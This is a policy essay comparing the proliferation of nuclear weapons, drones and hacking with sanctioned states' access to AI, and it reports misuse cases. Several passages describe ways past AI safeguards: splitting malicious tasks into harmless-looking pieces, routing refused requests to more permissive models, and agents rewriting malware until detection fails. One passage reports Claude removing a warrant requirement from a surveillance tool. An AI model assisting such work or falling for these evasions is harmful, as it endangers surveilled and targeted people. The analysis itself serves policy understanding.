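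Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the US State Department, saw early that the decision to build nuclear weapons was political. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) called it a "complex politico-military calculus" and urged the United States to work on the particular factors that mattered in each country.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

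The superpowers supported the treaty because each gained from it. *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27* (Conger, 1962) passes on a letter in which the head of the US disarmament agency was confident that the Soviet Union would honour an agreement not to transfer nuclear weapons. He thought Moscow did not want even its allies to have them. *Working with the Adversary* (CNA, 2023), a study of American and Soviet cooperation, covers the agreement of 1964 to 1966 that made the treaty possible. The main obstacle, until Washington dropped it, was a plan for NATO allies to share control of nuclear weapons. Moscow feared the plan would give West Germany a say in their use.

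It is hard to tell how much the treaty itself achieved. A government that didn't want a bomb lost little by signing, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea signed and ran secret programmes anyway. But inspections slowed cheating and reassured governments that their neighbours weren't arming. The nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament seems to have mattered less than some Americans expected. In 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, thought a major effort could halt or slow the spread, but that other states were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers kept racing. Nearly all of them did abstain, although the race continued for another two decades.

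### The states that wanted a bomb badly

The spread claim is more accurate about which states would be eager to get the weapons. Allison and Herzog list four secret programmes that came to light after 1990, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, all of which were hostile to the United States. Rivalry between neighbours also mattered. China's first test in 1964 strengthened the case for a bomb in India, and India's programme helped drive Pakistan's. But even between these rivals, the weapons spread slowly. India tested a device ten years after China did, and Pakistan probably couldn't build one until the 1980s.

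Some states with money and a willing supplier still failed to get nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 with much of its equipment still unassembled. Enemies also used force to stop nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

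Jacques Hymans stresses the failings of the programmes themselves. He wrote *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (2016) soon after North Korea's first test in 2006, but it reached the journal's website only a decade later. In it he argues that leaders rarely decide to build the bomb by weighing its advantages and disadvantages. He thought North Korea's leaders wanted it because of how they understood their nation and its enemies, but he doubted that their state could easily build it. One index of political risk gave the North Korean bureaucracy zero for quality, the lowest possible score. Engineers also have good reason to hide faults in a system where officials depend on the ruler's personal favour. The 2006 test had largely failed, which seemed to support his doubts.

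Weak organisation delayed North Korea's nuclear programme but did not stop it. The country went on to carry out five more tests, and the last, in 2017, was far more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. News.at's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that North Korea may have assembled about 60 warheads.

Hymans's broader point about delay has held up better. His 2012 article "Botching the Bomb" compared nuclear weapons projects that began before and after 1970. All seven of the earlier projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Although nuclear knowledge had become much easier to find, building a bomb took longer, partly because the states attempting it later had weaker institutions.

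### Could AI make secret nuclear programmes easier?

Allison and Herzog worry that AI could help bomb designers with what they can't learn from a textbook, such as how to arrange centrifuges or diagnose a failed part. AI could also help inspectors find hidden sites in satellite images or spot suspicious purchases in trade data. Their model gives one score to the ability to hide a programme and another to the ability to detect one. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection, and more states try to build a bomb once hiding becomes much easier.

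The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. The middle column is for the case where detection improves about as fast as it has in recent decades.

| AI progress | Detection improves as before | Large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 16% | Close to 0% |
| Steady | 30% | 12% |
| Very fast | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog offer these numbers as illustrations, not predictions. That caution is warranted because they set the starting scores, 50 for detection and 20 for hiding, by judgement, and their formula is very sensitive to the gap between the two. Inspectors detect about 98 percent of programmes when hiding is 10 points behind, but about 12 percent when it is 10 points ahead. The results therefore depend mostly on the year in which the scores cross. Even with different inputs, better detection helps less when AI improves very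 quickly. In that case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into export controls, limits on access to model weights, and reducing states' wish for a bomb.

AI would not remove the need for uranium or plutonium, and it would help with only some of the problems Hymans describes. A technician could use a model to learn how to balance a centrifuge, but that wouldn't make it safe to report that the centrifuge had broken.

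### Armed drones found willing sellers

Armed drones spread much faster. According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had them before 2011, and 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. The full text, republished by Al Majalla, reports that 11 of the 18 bought from China. The United States sold armed drones only to France in those years.

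The United States held back largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that restricts exports of large missiles. Its strictest limits apply to anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, which includes big drones. China is not a member, and says its export models fall just below those limits. It also asks buyers few questions, whereas the United States requires them to respect international law and can withhold spare parts and ammunition if they don't.

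Ownership of armed drones changed when China began selling them. The three countries that had them before 2011 were all democracies. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them, and nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies. Some of this difference may come from demand, since armed drones are useful to governments fighting rebels at home. But governments were fighting rebels before 2011 too, so the new supplier probably explains much of the change.

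When one supplier of armed drones holds back and others don't, its restraint mostly affects which country makes the sale. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey had become the largest supplier by 2021, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, even though the United States had loosened its export rules in 2020. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) puts the number of China's customers at about 18.

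### Owning drones and using them well

Andrea and Mauro Gilli thought fears about the spread of drones were exaggerated. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argue that advanced drones need specialised laboratories and factories, and that using them takes trained people, communications and other support that most countries lack. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they say that counting a country's drones is like counting its trains without asking how much railway it has. They point out that France spent about 15 years failing to develop a long-range surveillance drone before buying the American Reaper, and that Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake.

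They also doubted that Turkey and Iran were catching up, which now looks wrong. They noted that Turkey had not managed to copy the Predator, an American drone from the 1990s, and that Iran had a history of showing off fake weapons. Within about five years, Turkey led the world in sales of armed drones. Iran has since supplied large numbers of one-way attack drones to Russia, and others to Hezbollah and the Houthis. Both countries succeeded by building drones that were cheaper and simpler than the best American aircraft. A Turkish TB2 costs about $5 million by most reports, against around $30 million for a Reaper, and an Iranian Shahed may cost only tens of thousands.

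The Gillis' argument about use has held up better. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where commentators had credited larger drones with deciding battles, and found that results depended heavily on air defences, electronic jamming and the skill of the people on each side. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, likewise expected drones to be of little use against good air defences, though useful against rebels. The war in Ukraine supports both articles on this point. Ukraine's TB2s did well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion but were much less effective after Russia organised its air defences.

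Small drones are harder to fit into this account. Ukraine made well over a million of them in 2024, many for a few hundred dollars each, and they have become one of the war's deadliest weapons. They still needed people who could fly them, and Ukraine had a community of drone racers, whom Allison and Herzog mention as the nucleus of its military drone operations. Ukraine was also fighting for survival, which tends to speed up reform. These conditions make it a poor comparison for a government that buys a few drones for display.

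Few buyers accepted extra expense or risk to get drones sooner. Most bought them once a supplier offered them at a reasonable price. Ethiopia is a clearer case of urgency. It turned to several foreign suppliers in 2021, when rebels were advancing towards its capital.

### How North Korea and Iran learned to hack

Hacking forces are cheap compared with either weapon, and North Korea's, unlike its bombs, also brings in money. The country selects children who are good at mathematics, trains them in computing and sends many graduates abroad, where internet connections are better. South Korea has estimated the force at more than 6,000 people. The hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014. In 2016 they tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million, and in 2022 they took more than $600 million from a cryptocurrency network in a single theft.

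Iran expanded its cyber force after researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. The program, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, had destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. In 2012, Iranian hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. They also disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks. In a memo that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency judged that Iran had learned from an earlier wiping attack on its own oil industry.

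Copying also helped North Korea build WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals and hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. It spread through a flaw in Windows, using an NSA tool that somebody had stolen and published a month earlier. But North Korea used this excellent tool carelessly. WannaCry earned very little ransom, and a young researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address he found in its code.

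By the early 2020s, neither country had publicly shown that it could do lasting damage to well-defended industrial equipment. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges, several previously unknown software flaws and probably copies of the machines for practice. Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a serious military cyber force needs skilled people above all, as well as software flaws, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that brings them together. Stealing cryptocurrency and wiping office computers take less preparation, which is partly why two sanctioned states became good at them first.

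### What decided how far each weapon spread

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Armed drones | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None as scarce, though some parts are hard to get | None |
| Willing sellers | Very few, most of them secret | China, then Turkey and Iran | Criminals and spyware companies; some tools are free |
| Ease of copying | Easy for a basic design, hard for the material | Fairly easy for simple models, hard for advanced ones | Very easy, until victims repair the flaw |
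| Skilled organisation | Large, for many years | Large for advanced drones, small for simple ones | Fairly small, but highly skilled |
| Result | Nine states today | From 3 states before 2011 to 21 by 2019 | Many states and criminal groups |

The need for a scarce physical input did the most to keep a weapon rare, because governments could watch the input and refuse to sell it. Where a weapon needed no such input, weaker states could get it from one willing seller even if everyone else refused. Skilled organisation had less effect on who acquired a weapon than on what they could do with it.

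Training a frontier model is the route to AI that most resembles building a nuclear bomb, because advanced chips are scarce and a large data centre is hard to hide. But computing for AI becomes several times cheaper to use each year, which enriched uranium never did. Ordinary companies also buy AI chips by the hundred thousand, so governments have much more trade to watch than they do with uranium. No treaty requires states to forgo advanced AI, so a state that trains its own model gains prestige without breaking a promise.

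Renting an AI model resembles buying an American drone. The supplier can withdraw its support, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can look for a supplier that imposes fewer. Renters depend on the supplier more than drone buyers do, because a rented model stops working the day the supplier cuts off access, while a drone can fly for a while without spare parts.

Published weights are more like the NSA's stolen tool after it appeared online, except that a large model needs chips. Anyone could copy the tool, its makers could not recall it, and the results depended on the user's skill. Chinese companies filled a gap in the drone trade that American restraint had left. Chinese developers who publish their weights now do something similar, though they don't choose who gets the weights, and any recipient can pass them on for free.

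Stealing a closed model also looks more like stealing a hacking tool than like nuclear espionage, because stolen weights are a finished product. Pakistan still had years of building and testing to do after Khan stole the designs. North Korea's record suggests that a sanctioned state could find the few engineers needed to run the model, even if much of the rest of its government works badly.

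## What are sanctioned and weaker states doing with AI now?

In the best-documented cases of hostile governments using advanced AI, they rent access to it, usually from American companies, even though those companies refuse to sell to them. No sanctioned state is publicly known to have trained a model near the frontier or stolen the weights of one. Some middle-sized states train their own models, but these are much weaker than the American and Chinese ones. Many governments adapt a foreign model instead.

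### Renting from companies that won't sell

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran or Russia, but people in excluded countries still reach it through resellers, foreign servers and false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved its ordinary models, and the exception was a case of distillation involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

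Two Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts for domestic surveillance. Anthropic linked both units with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude in place of an engineering department. One of the tools it built was a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but secretly collected people's identities from social networks. Both units supplied data to a central system that kept files on people's beliefs and criminal records.

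One other Iranian user drew on public sources, including the names of American personnel in photo captions, to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. Another profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and used Claude to disguise malware. A third used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten of that user's openly malicious requests, but was less reliable when the user split a task into harmless-looking pieces.

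Much of Iran's documented use of Claude was against Iranians, whereas people who expect weaker states to adopt advanced AI once it is cheap mostly worry about attacks on other states. Adoption-capacity theory predicts this domestic use fairly well, since a state can use AI for surveillance with little reorganisation.

AI also seems to have sped up Iran's operations more than it changed its methods. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) covers January to June, when Iran suppressed protests at home and fought the United States and Israel. The security company concludes that AI helped Iranian hackers and propagandists do what they already did faster, but gave them no new abilities. The clearest effect was on propaganda. One group, which told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a customer, could make a two-minute animated video in about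 a day.

Researchers identified the use of AI in hacking partly by emojis left in the code. The security firm HarfangLab studied a campaign against Iranian activists by a group resembling known Iranian state hackers. It found that AI had sped up the group's work but had not made up for its shallow technical understanding. Nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield, though its internet blackouts would hide much of the evidence.

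Anthropic's report describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* places the cell in territory held by the Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had produced a working weapon.

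It's hard to say how much Claude contributed, because the cell already had the hardware and some expertise, and Claude blocked many of its requests. The Houthis have also been firing Iranian-designed missiles at Israel, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, since 2023. If the programme had succeeded, the main gain might have been that they depended less on Iran.

A case in Mali, one of the world's poorest countries, is a bigger problem for adoption-capacity theory. One consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. A project of that size would normally need a team of engineers. Under Horowitz's theory, a state must already have a skilled organisation, but in Mali a Claude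 subscription supplied part of that skill. The intelligence service still needed access to the phone networks, which a government can get much more easily than a foreign hacker can.

The report also covers rich states with good relations with the West, which an American list of rogue states would leave out. With high confidence, Anthropic linked an influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses.

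Russia already had capable hackers, and AI has let them automate more of their work. Anthropic describes a group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. Defenders used to slow such a group each time they learned to detect one of its tools. Anthropic says that delay could now almost disappear, "at least in theory".

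Claude helped another Russian user, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, get around sanctions by finding middlemen in China and Hong Kong for European goods that Russia could not buy directly.

North Korea's best-known use of AI is earning money. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had fraudulently obtained remote programming jobs and relied on Claude to communicate and do the work, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*. North Korea has sent programmers abroad for years, but they used to need good English and several years of training. There is less evidence about AI in its weapons. Hyuk Kim reviewed North Korean research papers for the website 38 North in 2024 and found work on war games and nuclear reactor safety. In 2025, state media said Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones that used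 AI. Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works.

Suppliers and governments can cut off users who rent access to AI, as the US government did in June, but keeping them out is harder. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that resold access to life scientists in countries where the company doesn't operate. The operator was back within days. It also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

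### Effective weapons from smuggled parts

Russia's most effective use of AI in weapons relies on technology much simpler than a frontier model. The Lancet is a small drone that circles over a battlefield and dives onto a target. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports about 2,800 documented Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, at $30,000 to $35,000 per drone. Some of the drones aimed themselves using smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers made for robots and cameras. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of its Lancets hit.

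If that is right, each hit cost about $39,000 to $45,000. Governments exaggerate such figures, and soldiers are more likely to publish videos of hits than of misses. But even if only a third of Lancets hit, each hit would cost about $90,000 to $105,000, and the targets are often worth millions.

Ruzic argues that sanctions helped produce this result. Russian engineers could not build elaborate systems, so they built cheap ones, accepted failures and revised the design within weeks of hearing from soldiers. Western programmes usually take five to ten years. He accepts that scarcity can also do harm when it keeps a country from critical technology or skilled people.

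The war may explain the speed better than the sanctions, because Ukraine, which has Western suppliers and money, improves its drones just as quickly. Iran's Shahed drones fit Ruzic's argument better, because Iran developed them under sanctions and before it faced a war on that scale. But the argument applies poorly to training a frontier model. A smuggler can carry enough Jetson modules for many drones in a suitcase, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of much bigger chips in one place and as much electricity as a power station produces.

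A freelance team in Russia tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team used Claude to write the software and tested it in simulation and on circuit boards. Its members claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and doesn't think the team was part of the Russian state.

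### What companies can't see

Most of this evidence comes from companies monitoring their own customers. For example, Anthropic based another study on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. No one could have made such a count for a downloaded model, because no one sees what its users ask.

Suppose a state has *N* projects that use AI, a share *r* of them rely on one company's service, and the company catches a share *d* of those. It will then report

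N × r × d

cases. If the company catches half of what happens on its service and reports five cases, the state could have 10 projects that all use the service, or 100 of which only a tenth do. Nobody outside the state can tell which.

The misuse cases Anthropic reported are not typical, because it chose the most notable ones, which make misuse look more impressive than it usually is. The people it caught may also have been more careless than those it missed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from reminding governments that it can monitor how its models are used, even when everything it reports is true.

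Anthropic reported that Iranians misused a closed model. From this, Hamdi Malik infers in a Washington Institute article that Iran may be using open-weight models for similar purposes, where nobody can watch or stop it. He also cites an adviser to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, who said in August that the force was preparing for operations far from Iran. As Malik reports it, the remark was about operations in general, not AI. JISS, an Israeli think tank, quotes Iranian military figures discussing AI in command and weapons, but they describe hopes more than working systems.

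Other evidence makes Malik's inference plausible. The Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* reports that Iran has built much of its AI on closed networks, using open-source and local models. A cyber analyst told the newspaper that what outsiders see is "only the tip of the iceberg". An industry executive quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Iran doesn't need a Western company's service for AI-assisted attacks because it can download Llama or DeepSeek. Both experts were judging what Iran could do or probably does, not describing a particular attack.

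Anthropic's report also includes a few cases of local models. The Malian platform runs entirely on them, so banning the consultant stopped his design work but not the platform. The Russian team planned to put a small language model on each drone. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences, later with targets in Taiwan, had a second model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of these local models only because the same people also used Claude, so the report would not include anyone who used only downloaded models.

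The Yemeni cell is a weaker example than it may seem, because the offline toolkit it built, which works without Claude, was software for simulating flights, and there is no indication that it included a language model. The cell could keep testing its designs after the ban, but it would have needed another model or human engineers to write new software as quickly.

### Theft

Sanctioned states and criminals have stolen some AI software and access to AI services, but no publicly known theft has involved the weights of a frontier model. The Russian hackers in Anthropic's report stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which may be more useful to a country at war than a chatbot, and spent several days working out how it was made. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

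The main accusations of distillation concern Chinese companies. Jayaprakash reports for Reuters that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing live customer conversations through Claude and training on its answers. A weaker state has little reason to do the same, since the Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If the accusations are true, Iran can get some of Claude's abilities second-hand by downloading a Chinese model.

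Aschenbrenner expected North Korea and Iran to steal superintelligence from American laboratories. The lack of a public case so far is only weak evidence against his prediction, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

### National models

Few countries could train a frontier model. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The United States had about 75 percent of their total computing power, China 15 percent, and all other countries combined about 10 percent. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing and probably missed some secret Chinese systems. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes large-scale computing and advanced model development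 as concentrated in a few countries.

Many governments are paying for *sovereign AI*, meaning models and computing they control themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes this as a niche concern that has become a widely shared priority, partly because governments distrust the United States. Chatham House points to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

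CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that the index tracks 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of them for language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they are built, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and four do both. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the 21 projects that do at least some training from scratch are all below the frontier, but their number has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

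Budgets vary widely. In November 2024, Lawfare listed a Taiwanese project that had adapted Meta's Llama for $7.4 million and a Nordic-language model that had received about $560,000 from the Swedish government. The larger programmes of 2025 and early 2026 had far more money and computing power.

| Place | Money or computing | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus planned with American partners; US approval for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips | Falcon, trained from scratch; K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen |
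| India | About $1.25 billion over five years; some 38,000 chips to rent at subsidised prices | Sarvam's models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters |
| South Korea | Roughly $380 million for a contest between national developers | Five teams at first, aiming for 95 percent of the leading models' performance |
| European Union | €20 billion planned for up to five centres of about 100,000 chips each | The best are from Mistral, a private French company |
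| Switzerland | A public supercomputer | Apertus, with 70 billion parameters |

Apertus gives an idea of the distance to the frontier. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

calculations. That is less than a third of what GPT-4 took, and Apertus came out two and a half years later. Better methods since 2023 make up some of the difference. But the Swiss wanted an open model for research and many languages, and hardly anyone there expected it to compete with OpenAI's best.

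A government also does not necessarily control the chips on its territory. American companies will use much of the computing in the Emirates, and the United States decides how many advanced chips the Emirates get. India's subsidised chips are mostly American too. These programmes make governments less dependent on foreign models, but they still need foreign hardware.

Governments also disagree about how much foreign technology a sovereign model may contain. In January 2026, South Korea dropped Naver, one of its largest technology companies, from the contest, partly because its model used a component from Qwen. Japan has been less strict, or may have checked less closely. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people read the configuration files of Rakuten's largest model, which the Japanese government helped fund, and found that it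 was built on DeepSeek V3. Most countries in the CNAS index accept a foreign base, as long as they can run, change and govern the model at home.

Among sanctioned states, Russia has probably gone furthest in training its own models. In November 2025 Sberbank, a state-controlled bank under Western sanctions, published a version of its GigaChat model with about 700 billion parameters and said it had trained the model from scratch. The model is nearly as large as GLM-5.2, but size is a poor guide to ability, and no known independent test has placed GigaChat near the leading models. Iran has experimented with a national AI platform from Sharif University in Tehran, which, according to the Financial Times, is meant to keep working when the country disconnects itself from the global internet. North Korea has not publicly shown a large model of its own.

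### If the open releases stopped

Sanctioned and middle-sized states both depend on other countries' developers to keep publishing model weights. CNAS (2026) finds that three-fifths of the foreign models that national projects build on are American, with Llama the most common. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Governments in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, among others, have projects built on Qwen.

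New projects may depend on China more than older ones do. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in July, says that Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open language models. That is slightly exaggerated, since Google, OpenAI and Mistral have also published weights, but the strongest recent open models are Chinese.

China may not keep releasing open-weight models forever. In July, its commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, including a possible ban on public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). Draft export rules followed in October, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as signalling a potential shift. Public consultation on the draft ran until November 15 (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The commerce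 ministry says the rules are narrow and most AI technology could still be exported. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the releases, but is not stopping them now.

The draft is also poorly suited to open releases. Exporters already have to register the destination and end use of a covered technology before they transfer it, according to The Indian Express. A developer can give these details for a sale to a bank in Jakarta, but not for a file that anyone can download. Officials will have to either treat publication as a special case, as the proposed automatic licences seem to do, or decide that publishing a strong model is an export they cannot approve.

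Open-weight models are now about four months behind closed ones. If new releases stopped, the gap would grow by a month every month until somebody else published a better model. After a year without one, it would be about 16 months.

An end to open releases would affect sanctioned states more than others. Thailand or Uganda could rent a newer model, though they would then depend on an American or Chinese company. Iran could rent American models only by deception, and if it rented Chinese ones, the supplier could watch what it did. Ending open releases would therefore do more than most chip controls to keep sanctioned states from getting the newest abilities. But governments would also be denying new open models to dozens of countries that have done nothing wrong, and would push some of them towards training models they can't afford.

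### Is this a rush?

The evidence shows sanctioned states rushing to use AI only in some cases, and hardly at all to build it, if rushing means accepting extra expense or risk to get a capability sooner. Iranian security units and the Yemeni cell used Claude eagerly, but they took on little expense or risk, since an account costs little or nothing and the usual penalty for misusing it is a ban. Russia comes closest to rushing, because it is fighting a war in which even short delays matter and it uses smuggled chips in its drones. But it has put those chips into cheap weapons rather than a serious attempt to catch up with frontier AI.

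Middle-sized states are moving faster to build models, since the number of projects that train from scratch has more than doubled in about 18 months. But most of these states want a model that works in their language and that no foreign government can switch off, and they accept weaker performance to get it. Well over 100 countries have no project in the CNAS index. Many of their officials and companies presumably use ChatGPT or DeepSeek, so AI is spreading there through ordinary use.

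Sanctioned states could be using AI more than is publicly known by running downloaded weights in secret. They are less likely to be secretly training models near the frontier, because such training runs are hard to hide. Nothing public suggests that Iran or North Korea has the data centre or the chips for one.
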